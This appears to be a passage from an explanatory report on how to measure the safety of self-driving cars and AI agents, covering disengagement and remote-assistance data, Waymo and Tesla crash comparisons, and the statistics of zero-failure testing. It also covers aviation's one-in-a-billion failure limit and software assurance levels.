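The greatest improvement is that companies must now also report immobilised vehicles and mileage from commercial service. Under the old rules, a car's record of interventions ended when commercial service began, which is when most of the driving happens. Counting hard braking has a different advantage, because instruments record it and the count does not depend on how nervous a person is.

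Each measure still has gaps. Braking hard for a child in the road meets the same threshold as braking hard for a shadow, so the DMV also asks what object the system had identified when it braked. The count omits cases where a car should have braked but didn't.

"System failure" may also be too narrow. It clearly covers a broken sensor, but if every component works as designed and the test driver grabs the wheel because the car misjudged a gap in traffic, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition covered this case because safety required the driver to act. Such misjudgments are among the most useful things to know about a car that may soon operate without a driver.

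The California DMV has not set a reliability threshold for the new data either. Its *Order to Adopt* requires companies that apply for commercial permits to submit their mileage, crashes, braking events, and failures or immobilised vehicles. These data cover events of differing severity and the mileage needed to calculate their rates, but the order sets no maximum rate, so the DMV still has to judge each record as a whole.

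The California DMV can also act without an incident rate, since a few alarming incidents can justify a restriction however many miles the fleet has driven without trouble. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after some of them drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

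### The people who help after the driver has gone

Human intervention continues after the test driver is removed. When a driverless car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can request remote assistance from a person in an operations centre, who might answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle. The NTSB found that after a collision between a Waymo car and a pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

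Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 such workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per worker. The workers respond to requests from any car and then return to a common pool, so the ratio does not mean that each one watches 43 cars.

The staffing figure does set an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. If each request took 30 seconds and the staff were never idle, they could handle about 3.5 requests per ride. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would handle about one request for every three rides. The true number could be lower still, and it cannot be calculated from the ratio of cars to workers.

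In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff helped their cars, per mile or per trip, and how often the staff's input changed the car's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervened, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Their reasons differed. Aurora said only that the frequency varied (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility said the figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. It said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

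Companies raised the same objections to disengagement counts, and the objections have some force. A car that requests advice it doesn't need would look worse than one that never requests any. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan, which would separate needless requests from important ones. The DMV's new metrics also leave out requests for remote assistance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a driverless taxi needs help once a day or once a month.

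Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving around them. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall.

### Advice and control

The companies' main argument is that remote staff advise while the car drives itself. SAE International makes the same distinction in its levels of driving automation. The car keeps monitoring the road while it waits for an answer, and it can reject a suggestion if its sensors show that following it would be unsafe. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to reach a safe stop without help.

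This makes a delayed signal less dangerous than it would be if someone were steering the car remotely. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, where about half of its remote staff work. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk, though it acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

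The rule that staff never drive has exceptions. Tesla lets staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

Markey's office cited one case against the claim that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without injuring anyone.

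Markey's office asked whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. The worker's location makes the lack of a licence a less likely explanation, because the staff without American licences were overseas. The NTSB has not determined the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the error was not one that only a machine or a remote worker would make.

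The Austin case shows a limit on the car's ability to reject bad advice. If a worker suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what it had detected, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The worker never touched the controls, but the one-word answer led the car to pass illegally after it had stopped as the law required. Remote assistance can count as advice under SAE International's definition and still determine whether the car behaves safely.

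Counting requests would not have revealed the problem either. The car sent one request, received an answer and continued its journey, which looks like a success in a log of remote sessions.

### What interventions per task would measure

Developers of software agents can calculate a similar rate by dividing the number of human interventions by the number of tasks. For the shop's refund agent, an intervention might be an employee rejecting a payment, correcting an address or answering the agent's question. The rate is easy to collect and helps developers plan how much staff time the agent needs, but it is much less useful as a measure of safety.

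The earlier formula gives the errors per task that get past a reviewer as e × (1 − c). If the reviewer also steps in needlessly on a share f of all tasks, interventions per task are e × c + f. This number falls when the agent improves, but also when the reviewer makes fewer needless interventions or stops paying attention.

The table shows these possibilities for 10,000 refund requests, with illustrative rates.

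| Situation | Useful interventions | Needless interventions | Interventions per 1,000 tasks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 2% errors, 70% caught, 3% needless | 140 | 300 | 44 | 60 |
| Better agent: errors fall to 1% | 70 | 300 | 37 | 30 |
| Calmer reviewer: needless interventions fall to 1% | 140 | 100 | 24 | 60 |
| Bored reviewer: 20% caught, 1% needless | 40 | 100 | 14 | 160 |

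The bored reviewer produces the lowest intervention rate and the most errors. A manager who saw only the fall from 44 to 14 might conclude that the agent was almost ready to work alone. The intervention rate drops least in the one case where the agent actually improves.

The figure can also improve when the agent gets no better and the reviewer stays just as attentive. The shop could send difficult requests to staff from the start, which is like moving a test car to the freeway. It could count each email as a separate task. It could turn off approval prompts, so the reviewer has fewer chances to say no. The developers could also train the agent to ask fewer questions, and it might then guess where it used to ask.

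People's answers to an agent's questions also need checking. If the refund agent asks whether an account belongs to the customer and a hurried employee wrongly clicks "yes", the money goes to a stranger. The log records only one intervention, handled in a few seconds, as it would have in the school bus case.

Waymo's replay method would help separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones. A developer could save the state of a task when a person steps in, then let a copy of the agent continue in a test environment where no real money moves. If the copy sends the payment to the wrong account, the intervention was necessary. However, the result depends on how accurate the simulation is, and a simulated customer may not reply as the real one would have.

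To find the errors that nobody stopped, which replay can't detect, someone has to check a random sample of the tasks in which no one intervened. In an audit of 500 such refunds, the shop would expect to find about three errors in the starting situation and about eight with the bored reviewer.

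## How many miles or tasks does it take to prove a threshold?

Suppose the shop's audit of 500 refunds had found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the rate the shop started with. A short calculation shows how many refunds the shop would need to audit to rule that rate out, and the same calculation works for miles, flight hours and tasks.

### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails on a share p of its tasks and the failures are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, a tester needs a test so long that a system failing at rate p would pass it only 5% of the time:

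(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Proving a limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Choosing 99% raises the requirement to 4.6/p, and choosing 50% lowers it to 0.7/p. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% when they test components, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND.

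A system that fails once during the test can still be shown to meet the threshold, but the test has to be longer. With one failure allowed, the chance of seeing at most one failure, e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + np), falls to 5% when np is about 4.7.

| Failures allowed | Exposure needed | Tasks needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 105,000 |
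| 10 | 17.0/p | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for no failures but would extend the test to 4.7/p after seeing one, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A zero-failure test can also reject good systems. A system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p tasks. Allowing two failures makes the test about twice as long but cuts the chance of rejecting that system to less than 3%.

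### Why RAND's figures run to billions of miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the best-known figure in Kalra and Paddock's report. A self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. If there were one death, it would have to drive about 435 million miles.

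Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it matches them. The table gives the results for 95% confidence. The second row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
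| A rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so much larger because the fleet will have some deaths, and the tester must distinguish a rate of 0.872 per 100 million miles from one of 1.09. The formula is n = λ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))², where n is the number of miles needed, h is the human rate, λ is the fleet's rate, 1.645 sets the confidence and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. The gap between the rates is squared, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

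Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Their RAND report concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet could now cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. But Waymo reached that pace after release, by carrying passengers, so their conclusion still holds. It holds even more strongly in aviation, where proving a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one.

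### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three pairs of counts are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded reductions that Waymo publishes.

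| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

With only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, assuming the expected 58 is right.

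The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. In most rear-end crashes, the self-driving car is in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious ones, driverless cars from all companies hit the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

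In its September announcement, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which presents an estimate as a minimum. The 841 is the difference between expected and actual injury crashes, and the expected number depends on how Waymo builds its human benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

People don't report every scrape to the police, whereas federal rules long required self-driving companies to report almost any contact. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which leave a record for both human drivers and self-driving cars. Towing would be a poor substitute because companies collect cars that cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the self-driving car was towed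 and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company logs an event whenever one of its own cars crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

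Federal researchers estimate that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no estimate of how many of those crashes go unreported, so those rates are probably too low.

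In its human benchmark, Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because crowded districts have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because the benchmarks differ. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. If its cars do more of their driving late at night than human drivers do, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

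### Peer review and an outside check

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer such crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

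The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, rather than adjusting the human figures. They counted "maybe" as a yes. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower.

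These judgements are subjective, but the researchers seem to have erred against Waymo. The federal reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as a definite yes, and in 42% of the maybes. Some of the smaller categories contain too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but that was based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The later and much larger count in Waymo's own data shows a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists.

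### What the critics dispute

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it produces fewer injuries however well it drives. Jang tried to measure this effect in crashes above a certain severity. Someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

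Jang's figures measure the severity of crashes but not their frequency. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Injury crashes and crashes with an airbag deployment both fell by 82%. This is a good answer, because an effect due mainly to empty seats would not appear in the airbag data.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in February, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. A trip is a different unit from a mile, since a robotaxi also drives empty to its next passenger. But even if half of Waymo's miles were empty and we divided all its injury crashes by the other half alone, the rate would double to 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Zipper's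 doubt now has little force for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, though it remains fair for companies that don't publish their mileage.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same areas. The figures include no freeway driving and hardly any snow, so California's regulators could learn little from them about how the cars would behave in a freeway construction zone. The record also combines data from many versions of Waymo's software, and an update can make older evidence less relevant.

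### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and a one-in-three chance of having none.

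At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A count of zero or one would already be good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, while a count of three would not. Waymo's count of about three crashes with "serious injury or worse" includes any fatal crashes, but leaves out those for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

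Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results make a lower death rate plausible, but the simulations can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

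### What Tesla's million miles can support

In September 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced that the company's robotaxis had driven one million miles without a supervisor in the car. Electrek reported that they had driven 620,000 of those miles in the previous six weeks. In July, Elluswamy had claimed "zero notable incidents" over the first 380,000 miles.

An average driver would have had a 35% chance of matching that earlier record, according to Live in the Future's *A Human Driver Had a 35% Chance of the Same Result*, which used national crash statistics. Teoh and colleagues' higher urban crash rate lowers the chance to 21%. The table repeats the calculation over a million miles for each kind of crash, generously assuming that Tesla had none. The human rate for serious injuries comes from Waymo's benchmark, and the other human rates come from Teoh and colleagues.

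| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Chance that average drivers have none in a million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 4.06 | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Any known injury | 1.49 | 23% | 2 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 81% | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 98% | 136 million |

A million clean miles would support the claim that Tesla's cars have fewer police-reportable crashes than average drivers, but would provide almost no evidence about serious injuries or deaths. Even that claim depends on what Tesla regards as "notable". Outsiders can't check this because Tesla withholds its crash descriptions from the federal database as confidential business information, according to Fortune (2026). Teoh and colleagues' method relies on reading those descriptions.

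Tesla's crash rate in Austin is also weaker evidence against the company than it looks. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles there up to February 2026, a rate that The Next Web called roughly four times worse than the human average Tesla cites. But these reports can include minor bumps that a human driver would never report, and the service had only begun driverless rides in January, so safety drivers were aboard for many of those miles. The rate is equivalent to 17.5 crashes per million miles, which is within the range of 14 to 64 that *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives for human ride-hail drivers and self-driving fleets in San Francisco.

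Tesla also advertises one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using Autopilot. People were supervising those cars, so the figure measures the person and Autopilot together and can't show how Autopilot would perform alone.

### Which human driver to use as the benchmark

The comparisons so far use average drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive people, so it reflects how people drive rather than how well they could. It is the right benchmark for asking whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer than they are today, but beating it is less reassuring to a passenger whose alternative was a sober and attentive driver.

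Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Neither text sets a maximum crash rate. In the United States, Teoh and colleagues found no national requirement for companies to report their mileage, so federal regulators lack the data they would need to hold every company to such a rate.

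A careful driver's crash rate is difficult to measure because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers' death rate were 41% below the average, the number of miles software would have to drive without a death to show that it matches them would rise from 275 million to about 466 million. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" to test how well its software avoids collisions, but says it cannot convert this model into a real-world crash rate.

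Other comparison groups are easier to count. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. The newer cars were safer, but comparing Waymo with them changed the result only slightly.

A regulator could instead require self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers. To show a death rate one-tenth of the 2013 average, a fleet would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death. People seem to hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers, so a system that only equals the average might not win their trust. But if self-driving cars are already safer, people keep dying in ordinary cars while the regulator waits for proof. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing slightly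 safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Kalra and Paddock also describe a looser test, in which a fleet has to show only that it isn't much worse than human drivers. This takes fewer miles if the cars are in fact better.

### How many tasks an agent needs

The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent, with tasks in place of miles. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Showing that it meets the shop's limit of one payment to the wrong person per 100,000 refunds takes about 300,000 refunds without such a payment, which is a month of work at 10,000 requests a day.

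Somebody has to check all of these refunds, and a payment to the wrong account is much harder to notice than a car crash. If the checkers find only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate that a clean record supports is twice as high. With the bored reviewer, who catches 20%, 300,000 refunds with no known errors would show only that the agent sends at most one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account.

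Many agent tests are tiny by comparison. Suppose an agent completes each of a test's 26 tasks correctly five times. After those 130 successes, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/130, or 2.3%. At 10,000 requests a day, a 2.3% failure rate would mean 230 failures.

Even 2.3% is too favourable, because repeated runs of one task are not independent samples. An agent that knows how to refund a broken kettle will probably succeed all five times, and the fifth success is little evidence that it can handle a disputed gift. Statisticians correct for this by replacing the sample size n with an effective size of n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task.

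| Correlation between runs of a task | Effective sample | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs are independent) | 130 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 1 (a task always goes the same way) | 26 | 10.9% |

A tester can't tell from a perfect score which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. The cautious reading is 10.9%. Repeated runs show whether an agent is consistent on a given task, but a tester limited to 130 runs learns more about the overall failure rate from 130 different tasks.

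Larger tests can have the same flaw. A developer might generate 30,000 refund requests by changing the names, products and prices in 300 templates. If results from the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 requests are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. A perfect score then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 900, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would support if all the requests were independent.

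### Cheap tests and real use

Agents are much easier to test than cars because a developer can run many copies at once. If a refund takes ten minutes, one agent would need 5,000 hours to process 30,000 of them, but a thousand copies could finish in five hours. The developer can run the test before release with simulated money, so failures hurt nobody. RAND's argument that developers can't gather enough evidence in advance is therefore much weaker for agents, at least for thresholds around one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

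However, the limit that a test supports applies only to tasks like those in the test. Waymo logged its miles in real traffic, but the person who writes an agent's test cases may not think of the customer who wants a refund for a gift bought by a former husband.

A test that leaves out a small share of real requests can greatly understate the failure rate. Suppose the refund agent passes 30,000 tasks, which supports an upper limit of 0.01% on its failure rate. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, and the agent fails on 5% of those, they add 0.05 percentage points. The overall rate could then be 0.06%, six times the limit. Another 300,000 tasks of the kinds already tested would not reveal this.

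The shop can reduce the problem by drawing its test cases at random from last month's real requests. If it already has a test with the wrong mix, it can use Waymo's method and weight each kind of request by its share of real traffic. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of domestic orders and 2% of international ones, and international orders make up 5% of the test but 20% of the shop's real orders. The raw failure rate is about 0.2%, but the weighted rate is about 0.5%. Weighting can't help with kinds of requests that the test doesn't contain. Also, for most agent work, nobody has measured how often people fail at the same tasks.

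A test also becomes weaker evidence if developers reuse it after fixing the failures it found. If the agent fails on 12 of 30,000 tasks and they fix those 12 cases, it may pass every task on a second run without having improved on anything else. To claim the limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need to run it on 30,000 new tasks without a failure.

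## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion target come from, and what does it cover?

Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the measured failure rates of an airliner's parts, because proving a limit of one per billion flight hours by testing would take an impractical three billion hours of flying. In the United States, they do this to comply with section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aircraft. The main guide to that section is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration. The circular is not legally binding, and manufacturers can propose other methods.

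### Severity classes and their limits

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, or on people in or near it, that results from one or more failures or errors. Losing every cockpit display is a failure condition, whether a power cut or a software bug causes it. The manufacturer lists the conditions it can identify, works out how bad each would be given the phase of flight and the weather, and assigns it to one of five classes.

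| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
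| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

From the minor category upwards, each limit is a hundred times stricter than the one before. Unlike the SAE levels or California's reporting rules, this scale specifies a severity, a rate and a unit of exposure.

Engineers predict the probability by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur, over the working lives of all aircraft of that type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA describes each limit as "on the order of" the stated figure because data on component failures are imprecise, and it may accept a calculated probability of three in a billion for a catastrophic condition.

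If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, manufacturers calculate its probability per flight and treat that as the probability per hour. They can't lower the figure by averaging it over the hours of cruise.

### The arithmetic behind one in a billion

British regulators developed the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. It takes three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
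2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from problems with the aircraft's systems, so those problems caused one severe accident per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. An aircraft might have 100 different catastrophic failure conditions. If each gets an equal share of the allowance, its limit is one in a billion.

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The first two numbers were rough estimates from experience, but the third, 100, was chosen for convenience. *System Design and Analysis*, by Europe's former regulatory body, the Joint Aviation Authorities, says the figure was assumed "arbitrarily". Without a fixed figure, engineers would have to analyse every system on the aircraft and add up the results before they could tell whether a design met the limit of one in 10 million. The British regulators found that impractical when they certified Concorde. With a fixed share of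 the limit for each condition, the team that designs the brakes can check its own work without waiting for the team that designs the rudder.

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. But the calculation holds only if the guess of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft is about right. An aircraft with 1,000 could meet the limit for each one and still have a total of one catastrophe per million hours, which equals the original estimate for severe accidents from all causes.

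### What the figure does not mean

One in a billion per flight hour is the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, although people often quote it as the crash rate that regulators allow for an airliner. If an airliner had a hundred such conditions, each at the limit, system failures would cause one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours. The original estimate attributed nine times as many severe accidents to other causes as to system failures. The FAA says its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

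Section 25.1309 also leaves airframe strength and engine bursts to other rules, and its probabilities don't account for sabotage. Emergency lighting and some escape equipment are exempt because evacuations vary too much for the FAA to define scenarios in which to calculate a probability, so it asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

In a large fleet, a condition that meets the catastrophic limit can still have a substantial chance of occurring, even though the FAA's verbal definition of the limit is that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of happening at least once. A hundred such conditions would produce about 30 catastrophes. No airline would accept that, so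 the scheme depends on most conditions falling well below their limits.

Engineers calculate the one-in-a-billion rate rather than measuring it directly. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup, which shares nothing with it, fails equally often. The chance of losing both in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can confirm each pump's rate on a test bench, but they get the combined rate by multiplying, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA therefore treats a low calculated rate as partial evidence, and does not consider it enough when experience indicates that the failure can happen.

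### Why no single failure may cause a catastrophe

The limit comes with a second rule, which is older and in some ways stricter. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer can't satisfy this rule by calculating that a part fails once in 100 billion hours. The FAA makes an exception only where any experienced person would agree that the failure would not occur, and it forbids using probabilities to make that case. A long record without failures is not sufficient either. An earlier version of the circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), says such experience "can never be enough".

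A backup can fail without anyone noticing, as when a standby pump seizes. This is called a latent failure. If the standby pump is out of order on one flight in 1,000 and the main pump fails once in a million hours, the crew loses both once in a billion hours, which just meets the limit. If the main pump fails ten times as often, the standby can be out of order on only one flight in 10,000.

According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which announced the revised rule, the old American rule did not stop the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now remove hidden failures of this kind where practical. Where that isn't practical, they must limit how long a failure can go unnoticed, for example with a self-test each time the system starts.

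### Why software gets no number

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break because pumps wear out and break at fairly steady rates. A program fails because it contains a mistake, and it will fail whenever circumstances expose that mistake. Nobody knows in advance how often that will be. The FAA wrote in 1988 that its probability methods did not apply directly to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. In its current circular, the FAA adds that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, since nobody can list all the states.

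Regulators ask for development assurance instead, which is evidence that a team specified, built and checked the software with a rigour that matches the harm it could do. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which sets five assurance levels.

| Level | Worst failure condition the software can cause | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
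|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At Level B, testers need one case in which the program allows reverse thrust and one in which it blocks it. At Level A, they must also show that the program blocks reverse thrust when either condition alone is false. Developers must also trace requirements to code and tests, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

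None of the 71 objectives specifies a failure rate. Level A is evidence of careful work, which can reasonably be expected to leave fewer mistakes, but nobody can convert that evidence into a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

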